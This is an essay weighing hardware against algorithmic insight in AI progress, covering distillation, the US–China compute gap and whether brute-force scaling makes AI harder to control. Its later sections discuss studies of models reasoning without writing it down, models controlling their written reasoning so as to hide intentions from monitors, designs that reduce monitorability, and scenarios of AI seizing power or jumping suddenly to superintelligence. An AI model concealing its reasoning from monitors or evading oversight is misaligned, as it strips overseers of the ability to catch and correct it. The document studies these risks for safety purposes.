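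OpenAI's total use of compute still went up. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and cites a projection of about $9 billion for 2025. GPT-5 therefore shows only that the final training run took a smaller share of OpenAI's hardware, not that the company needed less hardware to make progress.

The researchers expected the fall in training compute to be temporary because post-training would soon stop being cheap to expand. They predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

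All of this relies on outside estimates of training compute, and the comparison depends on what those estimates include. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training examples for GPT-5, some of the larger model's compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total.

### When data is scarce

A lab that runs short of human-written examples can use compute to generate data if a program can check the model's answers. If a model solves a hard problem once in every 100 attempts, a thousand attempts will produce about ten correct solutions without anyone having to write them.

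This works well in mathematics. In 2025, DeepSeek released a version of V3 that it had trained to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Other tasks are harder to practise or harder to mark:

| Task | What another attempt costs | How to mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Compute | The rules determine the winner |
| Formal mathematics | Compute | A program checks the proof |
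| Writing code | Mostly compute | Tests, which can miss faults |
| Writing an essay or a business plan | Compute | Human judgement, or a model that imitates it |
| Handling objects with a robot | Time and wear on a machine | Cameras and sensors, for simple tasks |

Essays are easy to produce but hard to mark. A lab can have a second model mark them against a list of criteria, but the marks are only as reliable as that model. For a business plan, it may take years to find out whether it worked.

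Data for training robots is slow to collect. A camera can often show whether a robot has put a cup on a shelf, but each attempt takes several seconds on a real machine, and extra chips don't make the robot move faster. Developers can run thousands of attempts at once in a simulation, but a robot trained this way may fail when real objects slip or bend in ways the simulation doesn't model.

As a result, labs can expect faster progress in mathematics and code than in other work that people might value more, as happened with early reasoning models. A high score on a mathematics test is therefore weak evidence that a model will give good business advice.

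Labs are trying to make more kinds of work possible to grade automatically. The forum post *Notes and updates on GPT 5* argues that broader ability will probably need much larger and better sets of practice tasks. It mentions "replication training", a proposal from the company Mechanize in which models practise by rebuilding existing software. A program can compare the copy with the original, so the lab doesn't need a person to judge every attempt. But this mainly extends automatic grading to more kinds of programming, and most jobs have no original to compare with.

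Practice takes compute, so a shortage of human data tends to favour labs with plenty of hardware. A lab with less hardware can avoid some of this computation by training on answers from another lab's model.

### Can insight make up for a tenfold shortage of compute?

Many AI companies have far less compute than the leaders. According to Ho, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Larger Chinese companies are also behind. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Kyle Chan's written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026.

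In the product model, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' hardware and the same data needs ten times the insight to match them. Ho considers whether the lab could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying its rivals' methods or training on their models' outputs. Any of these would have to help the lab much more than the leaders. If both sides become three times as efficient, the lab is still behind by a factor of ten.

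DeepSeek's record shows that a small lab can invent useful methods. Besides latent attention, it developed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. But Ho doubts that such labs will invent faster than the leaders, because testing ideas takes compute and some of the best methods help more in larger training runs. The leaders also pay early-career researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

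He also points out that Google and OpenAI developed transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a much poorer lab could have afforded the original transformer experiments, which used a single machine with eight chips. Rich labs may produce more of the big ideas because they attract the best researchers, rather than because each idea needs a lot of hardware.

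Teams can sometimes copy a new system within months. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team used limited public information to build a similar system within seven months. Ho estimates that the team's system used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2, but it scored about 80 percent on a standard measure, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Several labs also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

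A follower still has to work out the missing details and then train its own model. If training takes three months, the leaders have three more months to improve. Leaders can also copy followers, which is especially easy when a follower publishes its model. Ho concludes that copying is unlikely to make up for a tenfold gap.

### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation gives followers the clearest advantage, because the leader has already paid for the stronger model. In strict distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to all possible next tokens. A rival usually sees only the finished text, which contains less information, but it can still learn a great deal from the worked solutions in that text.

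DeepSeek tested this by using about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, to train several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Ho reports these scores on AIME, on a larger set of competition mathematics problems called MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
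| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability on MATH but lost most of it on the science questions in GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25 percent. A lab that wants a small model for school mathematics can therefore save a lot of compute, but a lab that wants a general system will save much less.

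The 32-billion-parameter Qwen also does nearly as much calculation per token as R1, because it uses all of its parameters for each token while R1 uses only a small part. Distillation at that size mainly reduces the memory needed to run the model and the compute needed to teach it to reason.

There is little evidence on how much distillation improves a model's general ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. People comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini, which was probably a distilled version, preferred the larger model only 56 percent of the time, but small models often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. Ho tentatively estimates that distillation can narrow a compute gap several-fold but probably not tenfold. A lab using distillation would still have to run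 its own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

Collecting enough text doesn't seem to be an obstacle. The R1 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, and if its allegations are right, MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in AsiaOne, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and built a set of 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach appeals to developers who lack compute because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

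People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer they give. The documents show that distillation is common, but they don't measure its effect.

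Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It estimates that GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11 times as much. The two models scored 148 and 150 on Epoch's capability index, a difference well within the margin of error.

If software generally improves tenfold a year, the passage of time would account for about a factor of three of that saving, leaving a factor of about four for distillation, copying and Moonshot's own ideas combined. If software improves only threefold a year, the remaining factor is about seven. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, so the real factor could be quite different, but the calculation fits Ho's view that followers can make up part of a tenfold shortage. Catching up has a limit, though, since OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2, which scored 154, by the time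 Kimi K2.5 came out.

### How large are the gaps?

In data from the first half of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Many of these open models are Chinese. The average gap in capability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so by that measure the gap looks about twice as long.

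The lag may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

The gap in hardware is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out how many chips would fit. They estimated the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips (90 percent interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

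Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. The gap reflects both the number of chips and their quality. Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 are about 2.5 times as fast as the H100.

But neither comparison measures what Chinese labs can use. They can rent chips abroad, and some restricted chips reach China anyway. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That is more than five times the capacity of the AI buildings at Horinger.

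Part of the evidence for this estimate comes from trade statistics. By value, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records in server exports to China. The two count differently, since China lists where goods were made and Taiwan lists where it sent them, and the figures include ordinary servers. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. If the estimate is right, Chinese labs have relied less on insight alone than the official restrictions would suggest.

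In late 2026, the US government tightened its chip rules, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes American labs and the government acting against Chinese developers together. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell whether they lacked chips or access to American models' answers. A growing gap would have supported the US official's view of distillation if the labs had cut off those answers and nothing else had changed.

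Labs with little compute may also have a different goal. According to AsiaOne, Beijing encourages distillation partly to make AI cheaper and easier to use in factories, where a small model that does one job well may be enough. Chinese models are also among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers choose between models from many companies. Usage there overstates their overall popularity, since most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter, but it shows that many customers will accept a somewhat weaker model if it costs less.

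## Does relying on hardware in place of insight make AI harder to control?

The product model gives Lab A and Lab B the same score, although Lab A relies on hardware and Lab B on better methods. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to worry more about Lab A in chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He tentatively concludes that people should not welcome faster computers, partly because powerful hardware could let them build AI systems they don't understand.

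### Bostrom's brute-force argument

Bostrom's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Hardware can partly replace software, so better hardware lowers the skill needed to build a powerful AI system.
2. Fast computers also encourage brute-force methods, which people can use without a deep understanding of the problem.
3. Brute-force methods tend to produce imprecise designs whose workings people understand poorly.
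4. Such systems are harder to control than systems that people engineer precisely and understand in theory.
5. More hardware therefore makes AI harder to control.

One of his examples of brute force is the genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate programs, tests them, discards the worst, makes altered copies of the best and repeats. The developers need a good test and a lot of computing power, but they don't need to know how the winning program works.

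Bostrom was cautious about the third and fourth steps. He wrote only that if brute force leads to such designs, faster computers would increase the risk in this way too. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, is a little firmer: less understanding and more brute force "probably increase danger". The guide also represents the first step as a curve through all the combinations of hardware and software that play Go equally well. Labs A and B would be two points on that curve.

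Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI risk, make a similar claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe modern AI as grown, not crafted. Engineers write the training program, but the training sets the billions of parameters, and nobody decides what each one is for.

Soares had already explained why this worries him in a 2023 essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He expects a grown system to pursue things that merely correlated with reward during training. He compares this to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people with a complicated set of tastes, such as liking ice cream when it is frozen but not when it has melted.

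### Do the premises fit modern AI?

The premise that hardware lowers the skill required is partly right. A hobbyist can now use Karpathy's public code to train a model that beats GPT-2 for less than $100, partly because hardware is cheaper. But the largest training runs still take a great deal of skill, because engineers have to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months.

History supports the second premise better. General methods that use a lot of computation replaced hand-built knowledge in chess, Go, speech and vision, as Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" describes. Modern training is more sophisticated than a genetic algorithm, because backpropagation calculates which way to adjust each parameter instead of trying changes at random. But developers still choose a score and use a procedure to find parameters that improve it, which is the feature that concerned Bostrom. Reinforcement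 learning is even closer to his description, because the model makes many attempts and training reinforces the successful ones.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, more or less concedes the third premise. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that the various methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a model to predict a very large body of text.

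The argument is weaker as a comparison between hardware and insight, because it assumes that people could have built an equally capable system by understanding it. Soares himself says that the scientists who looked for a working theory of thought didn't find one. With less hardware, the world would probably have had weaker AI for longer, which might have been safer, rather than an equally powerful system that people understood.

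A commenter on Soares's essay had a different objection. They thought Soares's contrast between building enormous networks and understanding minds treats parameters, compute and data as if only their quantity mattered. The people who build these systems do have to learn a lot about the details, but how much that helps them control the systems depends on what they learn.

### Two kinds of insight

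Someone can know how to train a good model without knowing how that model arrives at its answers. The insight term, I, in the product model covers only knowledge of how to train.

DeepSeek-V3 shows that developers can know how to train a model efficiently without understanding how it works. Its mixture-of-experts design saved DeepSeek a great deal of compute, but nobody can tell from the design what each expert has learned or why the model gives a particular answer. V3 reflects a lot of insight if we measure insight by training efficiency, but nobody set its 671 billion parameters by hand.

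| Advance | What it does for performance | What people learn about the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing model size and data | Reaches the same loss with less compute | Nothing directly |
| Mixture of experts | Reaches the same loss with less compute | Nothing directly |
| Reasoning training | Large gains in mathematics and code | Some of its reasoning, which it writes out |
| Sparse autoencoders | Nothing directly | Some of the concepts it uses |

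A sparse autoencoder is a tool from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It separates a model's internal activity into many parts, in the hope that each part stands for one recognisable concept. The first two rows belong to the first kind of insight, and the sparse autoencoder belongs almost entirely to the second.

Scaling laws let AI engineers predict a model's loss without fully understanding the model. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) compares AI training to industrial chemistry. Chemical engineers control the ingredients and conditions, and they know what product they will get. AI engineers also control the ingredients, but they don't know in advance exactly what the model will be able to do or how it will behave.

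This weakens the case for preferring Lab B. If all of its extra insight is about efficient training, its researchers may understand their system no better than Lab A's researchers understand theirs.

### Equal scores, different workings

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also explain why testing can't fully replace understanding. Many different parameter settings can give the same low loss, and the training data doesn't determine which one a model ends up with. Two models can therefore do equally well in training but calculate their answers in different ways and behave differently in situations the training didn't cover.

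Suppose two models both refuse every dangerous request in a test, one because it recognises what makes a request dangerous and the other because it has learned to react to certain words. Their scores would be identical, but the second model would fail when someone asked for the same thing using different words.

This supports Bostrom's fourth premise, because a system is hard to control if nobody can predict how it will behave in a new situation. But a small, efficient network can have the same fault as a huge one, so this isn't an argument against hardware in particular.

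### Models that learn from human text

Bostrom wrote before large language models, which turned out to be easier to direct than his examples suggest. A program that wins a contest among random candidates need not use concepts that people recognise, but a language model learns by predicting what people write, so it has to pick up many of their concepts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mention research that found patterns of activity inside a model corresponding to particular people, emotions and programming concepts.

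People can also direct such a model in ordinary words. A user can ask it to shorten a letter without changing the tone, which would be very hard to specify in a traditional program. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety groups, calls this a unique opportunity for safety because people can check the text for signs that a system intends to misbehave, though it says the opportunity may be fragile.

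Soares doesn't find the models' grasp of human concepts very reassuring. He argues that a model's good answers to moral questions mostly show that it can predict what people would say or want to hear, and are weak evidence of what it would pursue if it had more power. I think he is right that this evidence is weak. But a system that understands an instruction is still easier to direct than one that doesn't, and this matters a great deal for most everyday tasks.

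The advantage comes from human data, so a lab can lose it by replacing that data with computation. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list several problems that reinforcement learning brings, including representations that are harder for people to interpret. As labs run short of human text and use more hardware to let models learn from their own attempts, the models may become less like the people who have to direct them. Replacing human data with hardware could therefore weaken control more than replacing insight with hardware, though nobody has measured either effect.

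### Shaping behaviour through data

Data also gives developers a way to change how a model behaves. Alignment is the work of making an AI system try to do what people want, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that most current alignment methods work by shaping the data a model learns from:

- Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of tasks with good responses.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the responses that people prefer.
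- Constitutional AI uses a written set of principles and the model's own judgements to produce much of the feedback.

Developers can change a model's behavior without knowing what each parameter does, much as an owner can train a dog without studying its brain. This is a serious reply to Bostrom, because this form of control doesn't require the precise engineering he had in mind.

But data can fail to teach what its authors meant, even when there are no mistakes in it. The intended behaviour may be complicated, with many exceptions and fine distinctions. A shortcut that gives the right result in most of the training examples may be much simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to describe when a learner would prefer the shortcut:

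log(odds of the shortcut) ≈ k × log n − g × n

Here n is the number of training examples, g is how much higher the shortcut's loss per example is than the intended behaviour's, and k is how much more complex the intended behaviour is than the shortcut. The logarithms are natural, and the learner prefers the shortcut whenever the result is positive.

Suppose k is 100 and g is 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the complexity term is about 921 and the loss term is 100, so training strongly favours the shortcut. With a million examples, the terms are about 1,382 and 10,000, so training strongly favours the intended behaviour. The switch happens at about 117,000 examples, where the two terms are equal.

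In this theory, more data makes the intended behaviour more likely, and training on more data takes more hardware. Developers often shrink a finished model so that it needs less hardware and can run on a phone or a robot. The researchers expect this to make the intended behaviour less likely, because shrinking trades some performance for simplicity. Both points count against Bostrom's conclusion.

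However, the theory describes an ideal learner that weighs every possible setting of the parameters, while a real training run adjusts one setting step by step. In an experiment on a simple statistical task, transformers first approached a simpler solution and then moved to a more complex one, as the formula suggests. But the simpler solution was the one that worked on new problems, while the complex one had memorised the training examples. So more data won't always lead to the behaviour people want.

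The changes developers make through data may also be shallow. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite research in which further training easily undid a model's safety training. A lab can control a model through data while it keeps control of the model's parameters, but the changes may not last once other people have the parameters.

### Using compute to gain understanding

People can also use hardware to understand more, though Bostrom treats it as a replacement for understanding. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after first fixing bugs. Experts had previously needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, a single operating system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's resources).

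With these proofs, people can be certain of facts about programs that they would otherwise have had to take on trust. The proofs could also make AI safer indirectly, by securing the software that limits what a model can reach. But they are about ordinary code, and each one needs an exact statement of what the code should do, such as "this program never reads outside its own memory". Nobody knows how to write an exact statement of "this model does what its users want".

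Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have used a thought experiment to illustrate how little hardware alone would help people control AI. In it, someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants the universe to contain as much diamond as possible. The goal is very simple, but the researchers argue that people couldn't yet build a beneficial AI system even by brute force. Hardware can make up for missing insight into how to get good results more easily than for missing insight into how to give a system the right goal.

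### Does understanding a system also make it more capable?

Soares doubts that the two kinds of insight are separate enough for a lab to make its models safer by studying them without also making them more powerful. He expects that looking closely inside a language model would reveal a mess of coincidences and makeshift tricks that waste effort and cause mistakes. He thinks anyone who understood the mess well enough to give the system a chosen goal would also know how to make it faster and more reliable.

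He guesses that capability would improve first, because it is easier to notice that a system is doing something stupid than to work out what it is aiming at. Alignment would then always be catching up. He allows one exception. Studying an AI that has already corrected its own flaws might not suggest any improvements, but he thinks people would by then be in grave danger from it.

This is a prediction, and Soares doesn't give a measured example. The largest gains described so far, from the transformer and reasoning training, came from trying new methods rather than from studying how trained models work internally. That doesn't refute him, because interpretability hasn't yet explained enough of any large model to test his claim. If he is right, a lab that invests in understanding its models will also make them more capable, so they won't necessarily be safer.

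The commenter who objected to treating compute and data as bulk goods also thought Soares had the order wrong, and compared AI to early aviation. The Wright brothers tested gliders carefully, found that much of the published data on wings was wrong, and collected their own. By the commenter's account, they quickly solved steering once they had a glider good enough to steer. People may likewise need capable AI systems before they can learn to control them.

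The comparison works only as long as people can survive the failures. Soares argues that an AI system with a real opportunity to take power would be in a situation that no test had reproduced, so a theory of how it thinks would have to work the first time. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that engineers built early steam engines by trial and error, but as pressures rose, fatal accidents led governments to investigate, and safety came to depend on a proper theory of heat.

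### Are more capable models harder to oversee?

Developers often use a second AI system as a monitor, which reads what a model does and what it writes while it reasons. UK AISI, a British government institute that tests new models before their release, defines monitorability in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) as how far monitors can catch a particular system. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

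OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models could reason without writing anything down, since a monitor can't read unwritten reasoning. It compared this ability with perplexity, another way to express the loss. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, so its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

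Models with lower perplexity after pre-training were better at reasoning without writing. The researchers call this an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) presents further evidence of the same strong relationship.

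Better methods and data lower perplexity, as bigger training runs do, so this supports Bostrom less than it first appears to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks that compute efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If Lab A and Lab B have the same effective compute and enough text, they reach the same perplexity. Given OpenAI's result, we would then expect about the same amount of unwritten reasoning from both labs' models.

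#### New designs can reduce oversight

Some kinds of insight may make oversight harder than scale alone would. OpenAI found that certain changes to a model's architecture also improved its unwritten reasoning. An ordinary transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so when a problem needs a long series of steps, the model usually has to write some of them down. A looped transformer sends its internal results through the same layers several times, so it can do more steps before writing anything. According to draganover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. OpenAI's tests found Astra harder to monitor than earlier models, though a change of design is only one possible reason.

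*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) raises this concern more generally and proposes that companies track roughly how many consecutive steps a model can take without producing readable text. The researchers expect models with a high figure to also be harder to interpret from the inside, because they may follow several lines of thought at once or rely on concepts that people don't have. This is a forecast, not a measurement, but it shows how a clever design could produce a system that people understand less well than a larger, more conventional one.

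*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two looped models called Ouro on eight tasks. Adding loops increases a model's computation without changing its parameters. When the number of loops rose from four to eight, changes in monitorability, or how easily people can monitor a model, had no significant correlation with changes in the models' performance or how much they wrote. So monitorability doesn't depend only on how capable a model is.

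#### Scale has mixed effects

The evidence on size is less clear. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on how well models can control what appears in their written reasoning. A model that is good at this might be able to hide its intentions, so less control is better for safety. In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control, although the effect weakened at the largest sizes. Control fell quickly with more post-training and more time to think.

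Using more hardware therefore seemed to make oversight slightly harder when a lab spent it on a larger model, but easier when the lab spent it on longer reasoning. However, OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding about post-training, and may mean that the kind of post-training matters more than the amount.

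It is also uncertain whether larger models are harder to understand from the inside. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest larger models could even be easier to understand, because a model with more capacity may learn simpler concepts that many models share. They base this partly on double descent, a pattern in which a model's error on new examples rises and then falls again as the model grows. But they don't test whether people understand large models better than small ones.

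#### Insight can also restore oversight

Developers can work on monitorability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a post-training method that encourages models to include information about their eventual output in their written reasoning. The researchers deliberately made some models harder to monitor, and the method restored much of the lost monitorability. It also made ordinary models easier to predict on three benchmarks.

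This shows that the first kind of insight, insight into training, can increase control as well as capability. The results depend on what researchers are trying to improve. Labs have strong commercial reasons to seek better performance, and have had much less reason to look for methods that make a model easier to interpret without changing its performance.

### Low risk because of limited capability

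Anthropic has published a detailed argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined it for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

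If limited capability keeps the risk low, a more capable model is riskier whether the improvement came from hardware or insight. Lab A and Lab B would lose this protection at the same level of capability. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any of their conclusions in response to its comments.

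### The missing comparison

The best test of Bostrom's argument would compare two equally capable systems, one that relies on ordinary methods and a lot of hardware and another on better methods and less hardware. Researchers could then measure how well people predict, direct, correct and stop each one. No published study seems to have done this.

The closest result comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025), which compared models of different sizes that reasoned for different lengths of time. It found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more total compute to answer. In this case, better oversight came with using more hardware, which is the opposite of what Bostrom's argument would suggest. But both models came from similar methods,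 so the study compares two ways to use compute rather than compute with insight.

Existing models could provide a rough version of the missing test. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index with far less training compute. Outside researchers could give both models the same instructions and corrections and see which one follows them more reliably. They couldn't compare the models' inner workings, because OpenAI hasn't released GPT-5's parameters. The models also had different training data and safety training, either of which could explain a difference in behaviour. For a fair test, one lab would have to train both systems on the same text, with the same safety training, until they were equally capable.

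## Would AI that needs more insight and less hardware be safer?

Anyone who accepts Bostrom's brute-force argument should prefer Lab B, which relies on better methods and has a fifth of Lab A's hardware. But when researchers find a much more efficient method, the hardware built for the old one is still available. Progress can then be very sudden, and far more people can afford to build a powerful system.

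### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of hardware larger than a newly found method needs. Suppose a lab spends 90 days and 10^26 FLOP training its best system, then discovers a method that reaches the same capability with a hundredth of the compute. The lab already owns enough chips to do any of the following:

- It can train another equally capable system in about 22 hours.
- It can repeat the 90-day run with the new method. If the saving holds at that size, the result is as good as 10^28 FLOP would have bought with the old method. With compute growing fivefold a year, the lab would otherwise have waited almost three years for that.
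- It can use the chips to run many copies of the system.

The number of copies could be very large even without the new method. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, so the same chips could in principle produce about 64 million tokens a second. They could therefore run more than a million copies, each producing 50 tokens a second, although chips usually do less useful work per second when generating text than when training.

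The hundredfold saving in training wouldn't let the lab run a hundred times as many copies, though. Training compute depends on model size times the amount of training text. If the new method shrinks both equally, each falls tenfold, and the lab can run ten times as many copies of the smaller model. If it only reduces the text the model needs, the number of copies stays the same.

None of this requires idle chips, because chips running the old method can switch to the new one. Something like this happened on a small scale with reasoning models, when labs began running reinforcement learning on chips they had bought mainly for pre-training. That was a big change, but it happened over many months and in public.

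### A brain-like method

Steven Byrnes doubts most estimates of software progress in language models, but he expects a far larger jump from a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks another learning method will reach it with much less compute.

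His evidence that such a method exists is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The algorithm can't be extremely complicated, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fairly small genome. Yet people with this brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex does this, despite decades of research.

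Byrnes guesses that a human-level system would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. That would be about a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. By one rough estimate, a human brain does 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computation in a lifetime, which would cost around $200,000 at recent prices. The largest known training run used more than 1,000 times as much compute.

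He also guesses that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast about language models, allows millions of person-years for the same step.

This second guess depends on how the systems learn. Language models imitate human text, so they become useful early, but Byrnes thinks it is unclear how to take them much beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did by playing board games against itself. By the time it could do valuable work that language models can't, it would have overcome nearly every obstacle. More chips and training would then take it beyond human level.

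Byrnes estimates that the whole transition would take two years or less. He doubts that developers would release an early version, because they wouldn't need the revenue to buy more chips and could improve the system quickly instead. The public would then have no weaker version to learn from. He also expects that by then the world would have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems.

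Part of the essay is now out of date. Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then an unsolved mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize. He also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like Google. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's 6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm. Systems like these might find the brain-like method before people do. That wouldn't reassure Byrnes, who worries mainly about what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

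### Would a new method improve gradually?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Byrnes that a new method would probably work badly before it worked well. Someone would first get it running inefficiently on a huge cluster. That system would automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine an unfinished version of the method with language models, which would make the transition even smoother.

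Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core idea implies quick progress either. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers took years to develop it into today's systems. He also reads the history of board games differently, because programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. He estimates that even AlphaZero would need roughly 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human level to far beyond the best players.

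Byrnes answered that a half-finished brain-like system wouldn't impress anyone. He also doubted that adding imitation would help, because someone who automatically repeats whatever they hear learns less than someone who notices that they don't understand and asks.

Another participant pointed out that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful, so a partial copy should be useful too. But people may not copy the parts in the order they evolved. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

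Byrnes later looked for evidence in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he says some people expect researchers to come close to the best possible efficiency soon after they take up a new method, while others expect them to spend thousands of person-years finding improvements that add up to orders of magnitude. His low estimate of progress in the core learning method fits the first view better. He calls this weak evidence and says he didn't check whether image recognition is different.

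The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, mostly through five separate improvements, which looks more like what the second school describes. Byrnes could still reply that a brain-like method would improve faster than either example because each experiment would need so little compute.

Greenblatt has the better case. Neural networks were weak for decades before they became strong, and a lab with a promising but inefficient method has a strong incentive to try it on a large cluster. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make someone very rich. But the argument is about a method nobody has found yet, so the history of past methods makes a sudden jump less likely but can't rule it out.

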